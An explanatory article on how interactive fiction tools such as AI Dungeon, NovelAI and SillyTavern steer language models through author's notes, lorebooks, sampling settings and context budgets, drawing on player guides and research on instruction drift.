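# What hobbyist interactive fiction tools teach about steering language models

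## Base models, interactive fiction and the places where a model can be steered

Interactive fiction is storytelling in which a reader types what a character does or says and the story continues from there. For most of its history, authors had to write every branch in advance. In 2019 Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, released AI Dungeon, a game that instead generated the story with a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. The model would continue almost any story, but keeping it to one story, with a steady cast and no sudden, unrelated additions, was much harder. Over the next few years, players and a handful of small companies built controls to do this.

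Researchers call this steering, which *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) defines as "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior". The players started doing it early, with models that were awkward to steer because they had been trained to continue text and not to follow instructions.

### How a model continues a story

Before a model processes the opening "Mara opened the letter from the hospital. She", software cuts it into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, including the space in front of it, while an unusual name may break into several. *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2* explains that the scheme in GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind the first AI Dungeon, is a compromise between single characters, which are slow to train on, and whole words, which lose capitals and formatting.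 All the tokens the model receives at once make up its context, which has a fixed maximum length. Text that no longer fits has no influence on what comes next.

For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes a raw score, the logit. Suppose that only three tokens had any real chance after "She": "read" with a logit of 2, "smiled" with 1 and "cried" with 0. (These scores are invented, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.) A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

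p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user can usually change. At T = 1 the three words get 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they get about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the model writes "read" more often. At T = 2 they get about 51%, 31% and 19%. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the end of the context and runs the model again.

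Each token the model draws becomes part of the text that the next token has to fit. If the model draws "smiled", the following sentences will tend to bring good news from the hospital. The last few characters a player types matter for the same reason. *End of Input Tips*, a community guide for players, compares different endings for the sentence "Bryan is in the kitchen." Stopping at the full stop leaves the story free to go anywhere. Adding "He" makes the next sentence about Bryan, and adding an opening quotation mark starts dialogue. The guide also warns that ending on a space makes the output erratic, because many tokens already begin with a space and the model loses its usual candidates. This advice comes from trial and error, not measurement, but it is what one would expect from how tokens and sampling work.

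Suppose a player who wants Mara's scene to be sad types "Write a sad scene". A base model is a language model trained to continue text, without later training to follow instructions. It would treat these words as the start of a document, perhaps a list of writing exercises, and might continue with "in which two old friends part at a station. Now rewrite it as a comedy." OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to perform the task the user wants. In its example, GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

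OpenAI's remedy was to train its models further on demonstrations and rankings by human labelers. The labelers preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Models with this training are called instruction-tuned, and OpenAI made them its default in January 2022, when people had already been playing AI Dungeon for two years.

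A base model is more likely to write a sad scene if the prompt is text that one would naturally follow, such as "Mara had not slept since the funeral. She opened the letter from the hospital." Many of the players' controls refine this technique.

### AI Dungeon and its successors

Walton built his first version at a hackathon in March 2019. It used a small GPT-2 and only let players choose from a list of actions. The version that made the game famous came out that December. It let players type any action and ran on the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which Walton had trained further on about 30 megabytes of branching stories from chooseyourstory.com. More than 100,000 people played it within a week.

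GPT-2 could take in only about 1,000 tokens. Each time the player typed something, Walton's program sent the model the story's original premise and the previous ten prompts. Walton told Game Developer that the program also silently recast the player's input in the second person and cut off unfinished sentences in the output. He said he also had to work to control repetition, a particular problem with GPT-2 at low temperature.

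In July 2020 Latitude, Walton's company, gave paying players a model called Dragon. According to the announcement, AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, it was a version of GPT-3 that the company had fine-tuned, or trained further, on AI Dungeon data. Walton wrote there that one story had stayed coherent for hundreds of actions. The model still saw only the last few pages of a story, about 1,000 words according to Latitude's help page *All About Memory*. To make up for this, the interface inserted a text called Memory at the beginning of the context, along with World Info, and the Author's Note a few sentences before the end. These additions left less room for the story, so Latitude recommended keeping Memory under 1,000 characters, although it could hold 4,000.

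Players left AI Dungeon because of how it was moderated. In early 2021 Latitude learned that people were using the game to make and publish stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, its only supplier of models, prohibited such content, and in April Latitude rushed out a filter. Utah Business reported that the filter reacted to phrases as harmless as "an eight-year-old laptop" and that private stories were open to review. Latitude later admitted in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had wrongly banned some players, including for passages that the model had written. Unsafe material had turned up first in AI Dungeon's own fine-tuning data and then, after Latitude removed that, in OpenAI's base model too, so some players had been punished for the effects of training data they had never seen.

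Within days of Latitude's announcement, the reporter for Utah Business watched the chat server of a new service, NovelAI, grow from nothing to over 6,000 members, before the product had reached an alpha test. NovelAI launched in June 2021. Its *Models* page lists the early models: Sigurd (2021), built on the open model GPT-J; Euterpe (January 2022), on a Fairseq model; and Krake (March 2022), on NeoX. All had contexts of 2,048 tokens. If a turn of play adds 150 tokens, that context holds fewer than 14 turns, even with no notes in it. NovelAI reached 8,192 tokens only in 2023, with models it had trained from scratch, and since 2025 it has also offered an instruction-tuned model.

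Other players went to KoboldAI, a free program that runs on a player's own computer or on Google's servers. It can import AI Dungeon adventures and has the same Memory, Author's Note and World Info. In February 2023, hobbyists split SillyTavern off from an earlier program, TavernAI. SillyTavern is an interface with no model of its own. It connects to KoboldAI and to services that work like OpenAI's, so players can now use the same kinds of notes with instruction-tuned models.

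The companies built many of the tools. Latitude put the Memory, World Info and Author's Note boxes into its game, and NovelAI trained models and style modules, small add-ons that pull the output toward a genre or an author. It is less certain who first thought of the boxes, since AI Dungeon's *Reference Glossary* defines them without crediting anyone. Players worked out what to write in the boxes and devised formats for describing characters, such as W++ and AliChat. They also wrote software, including KoboldAI and SillyTavern, and hobbyists such as Mr Seeker and VE_FORBRYDERNE fine-tuned many of the models that KoboldAI lists.

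Much of what players knew came from guesses they happened to test while playing. The archivist valahraban later wrote in *AID-World-Info-research-sheet* that Latitude had done little to teach users how language models work, that players had to work backwards to understand them, and that some of the resulting essays may look wrong to professionals.

Most of these storytelling models were base models further trained on fiction, so few were base models in the strict sense. CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted NovelAI's Sigurd, described it as GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and short stories. KoboldAI's list includes a model called Adventure, which players must use in the second person because its training data was full of "You". According to the list, the generic models can do everything the others can but need far more guidance.

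How well these controls work depends partly on the fine-tuning. SillyTavern's *NovelAI* guide says that NovelAI's models continue a prompt where others would answer it, so a good deal of common advice fails on them. It recommends describing a character in plain prose or as a list of labelled attributes, because NovelAI's training data contains both, and advises against W++, which resembles nothing in that data. A format like the attribute list therefore works partly because of the choice of training data, and it may work less well on a model that never saw it. "Base model" still describes how these systems behave, but only loosely applies because they have been fine-tuned.

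### Where control can enter

Miehling and colleagues sort steering methods by the part of the model they affect. Input controls change what goes into the model, and structural controls change its weights (its trained parameters) or its architecture. State controls change the computation while it runs, and output controls change how the text comes out. The storytelling tools fit this scheme with two adjustments. Fine-tuning on fiction is a structural control, but it happens before play begins. The player can also discard an output and ask for another, a control the scheme leaves out. During play, Mara's story can be influenced in five places.

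- A player can change the text in the context, for instance by adding a short note about grief just before the last line. Author's notes and lorebooks (another name for World Info: entries that the software adds only when a keyword appears in recent text) work here. So do system prompts, the instructions in a reserved place at the start of the context that instruction-tuned models learn to follow.
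- Software can place learned vectors before the text. Inside the model every token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and training can find vectors that correspond to no word yet pull the story toward, say, Gothic novels. A short run of them is a soft prompt. NovelAI's style modules belong to this family.
- A program can alter the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Activation addition, a method from research laboratories, adds a fixed vector at this stage, for example one computed from the difference between sad and cheerful passages.
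- The software can change the output probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of "cried" in the example raises its chance from 9% to 42%, level with "read". A large enough negative number bans the word altogether.
- The player can choose among outputs: read "She smiled", press retry, and keep the version in which she cries, or simply type the correction. Whatever survives becomes context for the rest of the story.

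These controls differ in how much they leave to the model. A note about grief doesn't specify which words to use, so the model may express it through an empty chair or a silence. A bias on "cried" affects only that word, and is equally strong when Mara is crying with laughter. The controls also affect later text in different ways. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that a prompt's effect spreads through the model's layers and to later tokens through attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on earlier ones, whereas activation steering modifies the internal representations directly.

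### Four questions to ask of a control

Sampling makes it harder to tell whether a control produces the wanted change. A player who adds a note about grief and then sees "She cried" may think the note caused it, but in the example above "cried" would have come up about one time in eleven without the note. Turning a control up does not always help either. Miehling and colleagues tested a method that directs more of a small instruction-tuned model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Past a moderate setting, the model's answers got worse and it followed instructions less well.

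Interactive fiction is an unusually hard test of whether steering lasts, because a story can run for hundreds of turns while the context holds only a dozen or so. An instruction given once at the start will eventually fall out of the context, and its influence may fade well before that. This gradual loss of influence is called drift. Software can insert a note at every turn or apply a bias at every token, which keeps the control present but does not guarantee that it will keep having the right effect.

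Steering can also have side effects, such as flatter or less varied prose, and so can ordinary prompting. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested prompts that asked models to make a text, for example, harder to read or more formal. It found severe side effects in every model it tested, and rewording the prompts helped only a little. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering, and found that stronger steering generally increased both the wanted effect and the side effects. A player's report that steering made a story sad is therefore incomplete unless it also describes what else changed.

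Players rarely use one control at a time. A single NovelAI story might have a memory text, several lorebook entries, an author's note, a style module and a list of banned words, all acting on the same next token. Research has mostly looked at single controls or combinations of the same kind, and Miehling and colleagues note that nobody understands well how much each control contributes to the final output. On a test of truthfulness, they found that an attention control and an output control together could balance true and informative answers better than either did alone. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that learned input vectors and written instructions also steered better together, which is roughly the pairing a NovelAI player made by loading a style module and then writing an author's note.

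## Author's notes: instructions placed near the end of the text

The player types an author's note once, into a box beside the story, and the software inserts it near the end of the context every time the model writes. The note stays the same short distance from where the model continues, however long the story grows.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose that in an AI Dungeon story, Mara has just sat down at her kitchen table, and the player has put "quiet, grieving, small domestic details" in the Author's Note box. The player types "open the letter" and presses send. AI Dungeon turns this into "> You open the letter.", adds it to the end of the recent story, and inserts "[Author's note: quiet, grieving, small domestic details]" on the line above it. The model receives all of this and continues from the end. The player sees the action and a new paragraph, but not the note.

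On the next turn, the software rebuilds the context and moves the note to just before the latest action. If the player had typed the same words into the story itself, each turn would have pushed them a paragraph or two further back.

The note is one of nine parts. AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* gives their order:

1. Instructions, which go to the model as a system prompt
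2. Plot Essentials, the box that used to be called Memory
3. Story Cards, the keyword-triggered entries once called World Info
4. Story Summary
5. Memory Bank, earlier events that the software retrieves because they seem relevant to the latest action
6. History, meaning as much of the recent story as fits
7. Author's Note
8. Last Action, either the player's latest input or, if the player only pressed "continue", the model's latest output
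9. Front Memory, a text that a script can add after everything else

Several of these parts have plain headings, such as "World Lore:" and "Recent Story:". Only the author's note is in square brackets. When space runs short, the software trims Plot Essentials, Instructions and Story Summary before trimming the author's note.

Front Memory works like an author's note placed at the very end of the text, immediately before the model's next word. AI Dungeon's *Scripting*, the documentation for players who write small programs for their scenarios, warns that if this hidden text ends mid-sentence, the model may finish the sentence, and the player will see only the second half.

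In SillyTavern, the player controls the note's placement with two numbers, depth and frequency. According to SillyTavern's *Author's Note*, depth sets how far back in the chat the note goes, with depth 0 at the very end. Frequency sets how often the note is inserted, with 1 meaning every user input, 4 every fourth, and 0 never. The documentation's counting is a little confusing, because it puts a note of depth 4 before the three most recent messages, while counting from depth 0 would put it before the last four.

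The depth of an author's note can't be compared between programs, because NovelAI counts line breaks and SillyTavern counts messages. If messages are 200 tokens long, a note four messages back is about 800 tokens from the end, while a note three lines back in quick dialogue may be only 40 tokens from the end.

### Where the device came from

There is no known record of who invented the author's note, but the documentation covers part of its history. *Scripting*, a page Latitude archived in September 2023, describes a note, hidden from the player, that the game always inserts "three lines back". It also mentions that, because of OpenAI's policy, Latitude once limited how far scripts could alter the context.

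NovelAI's default is also three line breaks from the bottom, according to *Quickstart*, an unofficial guide for new users. NovelAI probably took the setting from AI Dungeon, along with many of its players. AI Dungeon has since moved the note. Its later scripting guide puts the note immediately before the model's most recent response, and the current order puts it before the last action, regardless of who wrote it.

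Author's notes rest on the idea that a remark about a story changes the story, which circulated among early users of GPT-3. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from July of that year, describes an experiment that placed four slightly different sentences, one per version, above a made-up title and author. The blogger discarded four of 24 outputs because they were not stories (a copyright notice, for example) and kept five story openings for each version. The post reports that small changes in wording produced radically different quality. Nobody rated the openings blind, and the sentence was always at the top of the text, so the experiment supports describing a story to the model but does not test where the description should go.

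### Why a bracketed note can work on a base model

A base model only continues text, so an author's note works as a clue to what comes next, not as an order. Suppose that in the training documents a remark like "the following paragraphs are scary" usually came before frightening paragraphs. Using the remark would help the model predict those paragraphs, so training would strengthen the connection between the two.

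AI Dungeon's *All About Author's Note* explains the brackets in much the same way. Writers of the stories in the training data often used square brackets to comment on their own work, so the model treats bracketed text as a description of what should follow, not as part of the story. The page cites no experiment, but the explanation fits what a base model learns to do. It also explains why *Scripting* suggests a note such as "the following paragraphs are scary" rather than a command like "write something scary". An author might well put the note above a chapter, but it would be strange to tell readers to write something scary.

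NovelAI made the convention more dependable by marking up its training data consistently. NovelAI's *Advanced*, a guide to special symbols, lists tags such as "[ Style: verbose ]" and "[ Knowledge: paradoxes ]", along with scene headings such as "[ London, 1821 ]". Both need a space inside each bracket, because brackets without spaces appear in NovelAI's data mostly around footnotes and clarifications. Style tags work on four of its models and knowledge tags on three.

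NovelAI tells players to "beware of the placebo effect" when they use brackets in ways outside its list, and says they will probably do better without them. So brackets, like NovelAI's attribute lists for characters, help mainly where the training data gave them a meaning. Players tried other uses anyway, and *Author's Note guide*, which NovelAI players wrote, suggests "[ Fact: no starships have gravity ]", using a tag they made up. The guide calls the method primitive and experimental, and recommends the colon because it makes the line look less like a stray piece of the story.

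Writers have less reason to avoid commands with instruction-tuned models, and most of SillyTavern's sample notes are commands or statements of fact. One is a request for a reply in the style of Edgar Allan Poe, and another is a statement that a character cannot speak and must use hand signals. SillyTavern also suggests using the note in place of instructions on models without instruction tuning, where it is much less certain to work.

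### What the guides recommended

Nearly all the guides advise keeping notes short and specific. AI Dungeon once limited notes to 300 characters, and its *What is Author's Note?* from that period calls "Fantasy story" too simple and recommends something like "Dark fantasy-horror story. World corrupted by evil magic." It adds that some players wrote only comma-separated keywords. *Quickstart* recommends adjectives. The later AI Dungeon guide sets a limit of three or four sentences, saying that the model will otherwise focus on the note and neglect recent events in the story.

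The guides also agree that a note has more influence the closer it is to the end. NovelAI's *Story Settings* describes the author's note as a "supercharged version" of Memory, which goes at the top. SillyTavern and *Quickstart* both state the rule directly, and *End of Input Tips* says that the last token matters more than anything else in the context. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because players read and linked to each other's pages, and a rule that one of them had found by trial and error could easily spread to the rest.

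Some players thought the note was too strong to be useful. *Blip's Beginner Guide to NovelAI*, a player's guide from 2023, tells beginners: "Ignore Author's Note. It's a trap." Blip warns that text so close to the end easily makes the model loop or fixate. AI Dungeon gives scenario writers similar but milder advice. Many of them leave the box blank, and it recommends that anyone unsure of the box's purpose do the same.

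*Author's Note guide* seems to contradict Blip by saying that the story's text matters far more than the note, and that a note usually cannot change the prose abruptly. Both may be right, because they are describing different things. Thousands of words of existing prose show the model how the sentences should sound, and a five-word style tag has to counteract all of them. A note about an event or an object has much less to counteract. If the note mentions a dragon and nothing else in the context does, the dragon's only source is a line right next to where the model is writing.

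Notes about events can also go out of date. *Scripting* gives "a dragon will show up soon" as an example, and *Quickstart* gives "[ Jack gets stabbed ]". The software reinserts these words unchanged on every turn, so after the dragon has landed, "a dragon will show up soon" still appears, now after the description of the landing. A model that continues this text sensibly may well bring a second dragon. That would explain at least some of the fixations Blip describes, and it is a reason to follow NovelAI's advice to keep the box up to date.

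A note's text can also leak into the story. In the example in *Quickstart*, a mighty warlord turns to face his foe and the next line reads "Style: Epic, Grandiose, Wuxia;". This is ordinary behaviour for a base model, because if a line of that form keeps appearing between paragraphs of the context, another one is a plausible continuation. *Quickstart* recommends setting the note apart with brackets and a line of three asterisks, which marks a scene break. It describes leaks as rare in NovelAI's models, and NovelAI likewise reports that its newer models seldom copy hidden text.

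Some players exploited the same weakness by putting a sentence of ordinary prose in the box, such as "Something was wrong," instead of a description. The model receives it on every turn as part of the story, as if the narrator had just had the thought. According to *Author's Note guide*, this can sustain a mood better than any other method, but the sentence often lands awkwardly between two paragraphs that have nothing to do with it. The guide says the safest use of the box is as a notepad, with two hash signs at the start of the line to keep it out of the context.

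### Does it help to be near the end?

The guides don't describe a controlled test of the placement rule, though one would be easy to run. One could generate a few hundred continuations of a story with a note at the top and a few hundred with the same note three lines from the end, then ask readers to rate them without knowing where the note was.

Placing an author's note near the end of the text can help only if the model gives more weight to recent text, or if the text between the note and the token being written somehow weakens the note. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads (the units that draw information from earlier text) divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head divided it evenly, a note of 30 tokens in a context of 2,000 would get 1.5% of the weight wherever it stood.

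In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related problem, the fading influence of a system prompt at the start of a long conversation. They wrote 100 system prompts asking for things like a particular character, answer format or language, and tested them on chat models that are now several generations old. They paired each prompt with a probe question and a small program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

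In one experiment, two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. To measure how well one copy still followed its prompt at a given round, researchers replaced the other copy's message at that point with a probe question. Across 200 conversations, the scores declined within the eight rounds. The model also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only pick up from the partner's messages. Players of interactive fiction would recognise this, since a story's recent text tends to affect what the model writes more than a description given long before.

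Li and colleagues then measured how much attention a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to its system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had divided its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly. They explain the pattern with a geometric argument derived for a simplified model. The vectors of text the model writes itself stay within a narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while another speaker's words add new directions.

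If this account is right, a model that continues its own text without interruption should show no such drop. Interactive fiction falls in between, because the model writes most of the words but the player interrupts on every turn. The account is still a hypothesis because, as Li and colleagues point out, they observed drift and falling attention together but did not show that one caused the other.

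They compared three remedies. The simplest was to repeat the system prompt, hidden from the user, before the user's messages. This closely resembles an author's note, but the repeated prompts took up a substantial part of the context, while an author's note appears only once. Another remedy, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

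Their own remedy, split-softmax, changes the attention weights directly. If the system prompt receives a share π of a head's attention, split-softmax replaces that share with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

All three remedies made the model somewhat worse at MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so Li and colleagues compared them at equal drops in MMLU score. Split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repetition did. Guidance worked very well in the first round but became less effective after that. Split-softmax was ahead in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones.

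The later rounds are the relevant ones for a story of several hundred turns, so this result is mildly encouraging for the players' method. But the experiment is small to extrapolate from, since it used only five of the 100 prompts and conversations of eight rounds. Repetition is also practical for players on a hosted service, because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, which they don't have.

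### Reminders in current models

The best recent evidence comes from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest turns on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. The judges were not told which persona the model was supposed to play.

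The reminders in this study worked almost exactly like an author's note. The software inserted a message into the context for the student's next reply only, then removed it. The friend never received the message. On the fixed schedule, the software did this after turns 8, 16 and 24, or once every four student replies. A SillyTavern user would get the same schedule by setting the frequency to 4. On the adaptive schedule, it did so whenever the symptom score had moved more than about four points from its first value.

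| Inserted text | Schedule | Reduction in rate of drift | Mean score, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 27.5 to 7.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 26.3 to 13.2 |
| Full persona | Adaptive | 38% | 26.2 to 12.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 22% | 26.9 to 10.9 |
| Two-sentence reminder | Adaptive | 27% | 26.6 to 10.6 |
| Correction naming the behaviour | Adaptive | 87% | 26.6 to 18.9 |

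Without reminders, the students lost most of their symptoms within 28 turns, so recent models still drift substantially, at least with this kind of persona. Every kind of reminder slowed the drift without stopping it.

The two-sentence reminder was an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. One of SillyTavern's sample notes is similar: "Remember the instructions you were given at the beginning of this chat." Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than referring to it. Leins and colleagues call this advantage tentative because it was clear only when they pooled the two levels of symptoms. For the moderate persona alone, the short reminder had no statistically significant effect. A player who wants a subtle trait to last would therefore do better to state it in the note than to refer to an earlier description.

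The benefit also wore off quickly. With the full persona, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those without one. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the steep early decline, before any reminders. Still, it suggests that the model drifts between notes when they are inserted only occasionally. In separate runs, five reminders per conversation did slightly better than three.

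Adaptive timing brought no overall gain, and it usually required at least as many reminders as the fixed schedule because the models drifted past the threshold so often. Leins and colleagues suggest that this kind of trigger always comes late, because it fires only after the model has drifted. AI Dungeon inserts a note on every turn, which is crude but avoids that delay.

The 87% figure warrants more caution than the others. In this condition, a separate model received the persona, the last four messages and a list of the 18 symptoms with their target and current scores, and wrote a fresh instruction of two to four sentences. Leins and colleagues tested these elements only together, so any of them could have produced the improvement. The judges, none of whom were human, scored the conversations on the same 18 symptoms, so the instructions may have raised the questionnaire scores without making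 the student more convincing overall. The targets came from the model's own behaviour in the first four turns, which may not have matched the persona.

The percentage also covers only the period after turn 8. With these corrections, the score still fell by nearly eight points on average. Judging by the fitted rate of decline, only about 1.6 of those points were lost after turn 8.

Still, attentive players did something similar by hand. A player who noticed that Mara had become oddly cheerful could change the note to "Mara forces a smile; her hands shake" for the next few turns. The player was then doing the separate model's job, but judging the whole story instead of 18 scores.

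Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about drift. In *Drift No More?*, they argue that it settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower, instead of growing without limit. They had three open models play customers of a shop or an airline, and measured how far each model's next-token probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's in the same conversation. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings by 16% to 27%.

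To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, a + b × D, where D is the current divergence. The estimated level is D = −a/b, where the change is zero. With reminders, it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose slightly for LLaMA-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7, contrary to the general claim.

The fit for the larger model also gives little support to a force that pulls the model back. Without reminders b was −1.05, so the next turn's divergence is about 15.5 − 0.05 × D and hardly depends on the current turn's. Random variation around a fixed level would look the same. Divergence did not build up over these short conversations, but in the longer ones that Leins and colleagues ran, scores without reminders were still falling at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that the other side's questions keep reminding customers with a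 task of their goal, whereas the friend in their study never restated the student's persona.

### Placement in long contexts

Contexts are much longer now than when author's notes were new. AI Dungeon's *New Player Guide* describes contexts of 16,000 tokens, enough for over 100 actions, and of 32,000, enough for well over 200. An instruction typed at the start of a story can therefore stay in the context for an entire evening. But once a 32,000-token context is full, a 30-token instruction makes up only about a thousandth of the text.

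Larger context windows do not seem to have solved the problem. Leins and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Preston Robinette and others, who found that models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. Repeating the instructions was one of the remedies that helped. Leins and colleagues also cite work from the same year by Suketu Patel and others, which attributes the decline to the attention mechanism's inability to give the task more weight as competing text accumulates.

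AI Dungeon now lets players put instructions both in the system prompt at the start of the text and in the author's note near the end. Its developer advises players to try the system prompt first and to use the note if that fails.

The experiments by Li, Leins and Dongre and their colleagues support using a late reminder as well as an early instruction. In all three, though, the researchers kept the original instruction and added further text, so part of the benefit may come from repetition rather than position. None of them compared different depths, so players choosing whether to place a note one message back or ten still have only the guides' rule of thumb and their own trials.

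## Lorebooks: text added when a keyword appears

An author's note goes to the model on every turn, so it has to stay short. Most facts about a fictional world matter only now and then. Suppose Mara has an older brother, Ned, who keeps bees and is deaf in his left ear. These details matter when Ned is in the scene, but the rest of the time they take up room that the story could use. With a lorebook, the player writes them once and the software adds them when Ned's name comes up.

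Each entry has a text and one or more keys, the words that trigger it. Only the text reaches the model, so both NovelAI and SillyTavern tell players to name the subject there. If an entry titled "Ned" reads "Keeps bees, deaf in his left ear", the model receives the description without the name.

### From keyword to context

Before each output, the software goes through roughly these steps:

1. Scan the recent story for the keys of every entry.
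2. Collect the entries whose keys appear, plus any that the player has marked as always on.
3. Sort them by priority.
4. Add them one by one until they reach a token budget.
5. Trim or drop whatever doesn't fit.
6. Insert the rest at their places in the context.

The programs differ in how far back they scan. NovelAI's *Lorebook* describes a search range of up to 10,000 characters of story, while SillyTavern's *World Info* describes one measured in messages. In *World Info Encyclopedia* (2023), a player who writes as kingbri recommends keeping SillyTavern's default of two messages for ordinary chats, but scans 15 for adventures.

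Keys can also be combined. In NovelAI, the key "Ned & bees" triggers an entry only if both words are in the search range. SillyTavern has a second list of keys, and the player chooses whether the entry requires any of them, requires all of them, is blocked if any of them appear, or is blocked only if all of them appear. An entry about Ned's honey shed could have "shed" as its main key and also require "Ned" or "honey", so that a neighbour's tool shed wouldn't trigger it.

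Entries can also trigger each other. NovelAI calls this cascading activation, and SillyTavern calls it recursive scanning. In SillyTavern's example, a message mentions only Bessie. Her entry describes her as a cow and a friend of Rufus, so the software also loads the entry explaining that Rufus is a dog. Long chains can use up the budget, so SillyTavern lets players limit the number of steps and gives priority to entries whose keys appear in the chat itself. NovelAI warns that the entry that started the chain may not fit, in which case the model would receive the entry about Rufus but not the one about Bessie.

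When space is short, NovelAI handles entries from the highest "insertion order" to the lowest. An entry can also reserve tokens, which the software sets aside before it places anything. Suppose 300 tokens are free, and a 250-token entry about the village and a 100-token entry about Ned have both matched. The village entry has the higher insertion order. Without a reservation, it uses 250 tokens, and the software cuts Ned's entry in half, or leaves it out if the player has chosen "Do Not Trim". If Ned's entry reserves 100 tokens, only 200 are left for the village entry.

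SillyTavern uses the same term slightly differently. A higher order number gives an entry priority for space but also puts it nearer the end of the context. NovelAI controls position with a separate setting. Players who move a lorebook between the two programs should check these numbers.

NovelAI has dropped most of these settings for its newer models. GLM-4.6 and Xialong have no placement settings, but they have more elaborate conditions, such as whether another entry is active. According to the unofficial guide *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, the default search range is now 150,000 characters. At about four characters per token, that is 37,500 tokens, or roughly the whole context. A single mention of Ned can therefore keep his entry in the context for a very long time. This makes missed triggers rarer, but more entries compete for the space available to them, which is up to half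 of the context according to the guide.

### A budget in numbers

AI Dungeon first sets aside room for what it calls required text, which is everything except the story cards (its lorebook entries), the story's history and the Memory Bank. It then gives about a quarter of the remaining tokens to story cards, half to history and a quarter to the Memory Bank.

If required text takes up 1,200 tokens of a 4,000-token context, 2,800 remain. Story cards get about 700, history 1,400 and memories 700. The budget for cards also determines how far back the software looks for triggers. It searches at least the last four actions, and if cards get more than 500 tokens, it searches one action for every 100 tokens. With 700 tokens, it searches the last seven.

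| Context | Required text | Story cards | History | Memories | Actions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,400 | 700 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 4 |
| 16,000 | 1,200 | 3,700 | 7,400 | 3,700 | 37 |

As the second row shows, when a player adds 800 tokens of instructions, the model receives 200 fewer tokens of lore and the keyword search covers three fewer actions. Ned's card could drop out of a scene even if the new instructions are unrelated to him.

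### What can go wrong with Ned

If the key is "Ned Harrow", the entry will rarely load, because the story will mostly use just "Ned". AI Dungeon similarly recommends the key "Jack" for a character called Jack Johnson. Even the key "Ned" fails once the story has used only "he" or "her brother" for longer than the search range. SillyTavern's "sticky" setting helps by keeping an entry active for a chosen number of messages after its key appears.

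No choice of key helps when the model itself brings Ned into a scene. The software scans for keys before the model writes, so the model writes that paragraph without Ned's entry and may well give him perfect hearing. The software adds the entry on the next turn, after any mistake is already part of the story.

A key can also match too much. AI Dungeon ignores capitals and finds triggers inside longer words, so "Ned" matches "opened", "turned" and "listened", and his card would load in nearly every scene. AI Dungeon's *How do I manage my Context?* gives the example of "Em", a nickname for Emily, which also matches "Empire", "Gems" and "Them". SillyTavern avoids this by default by matching single-word keys only against whole words.

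False triggers do more harm when the token budget is tight. Suppose Mara meets four neighbours at a village fair, and each neighbour's card, like Ned's, is 150 tokens long. The five cards need 750 tokens, but only 700 are available. AI Dungeon ranks cards by how recently and how often their triggers appeared. If every "opened" and "turned" counts as a mention of Ned, his card will rank near the top and may displace the card of a neighbour who is speaking.

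Sometimes the entry loads correctly but the model ignores it. For example, Ned's card is in the context, but he still turns towards a whisper on his left. According to SillyTavern, inserting an entry does not guarantee that its content will appear in the output. *What happened to Worlds and World Info?*, an older AI Dungeon help page, adds that the model may not repeat the information correctly.

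An entry's format can leak into the story, as an author's note can. If Ned's entry reads "[Ned Harrow: beekeeper, deaf(left ear)]", the model may end a paragraph with "[Mara: tired, hopeful]". kingbri says this is more likely with several bracketed entries, and suggests enclosing them all in a single pair of brackets. One always-on entry contains only the opening bracket, another contains only the closing one, and their order numbers place all the other entries between them. NovelAI also has a switch that stops the model from writing square brackets.

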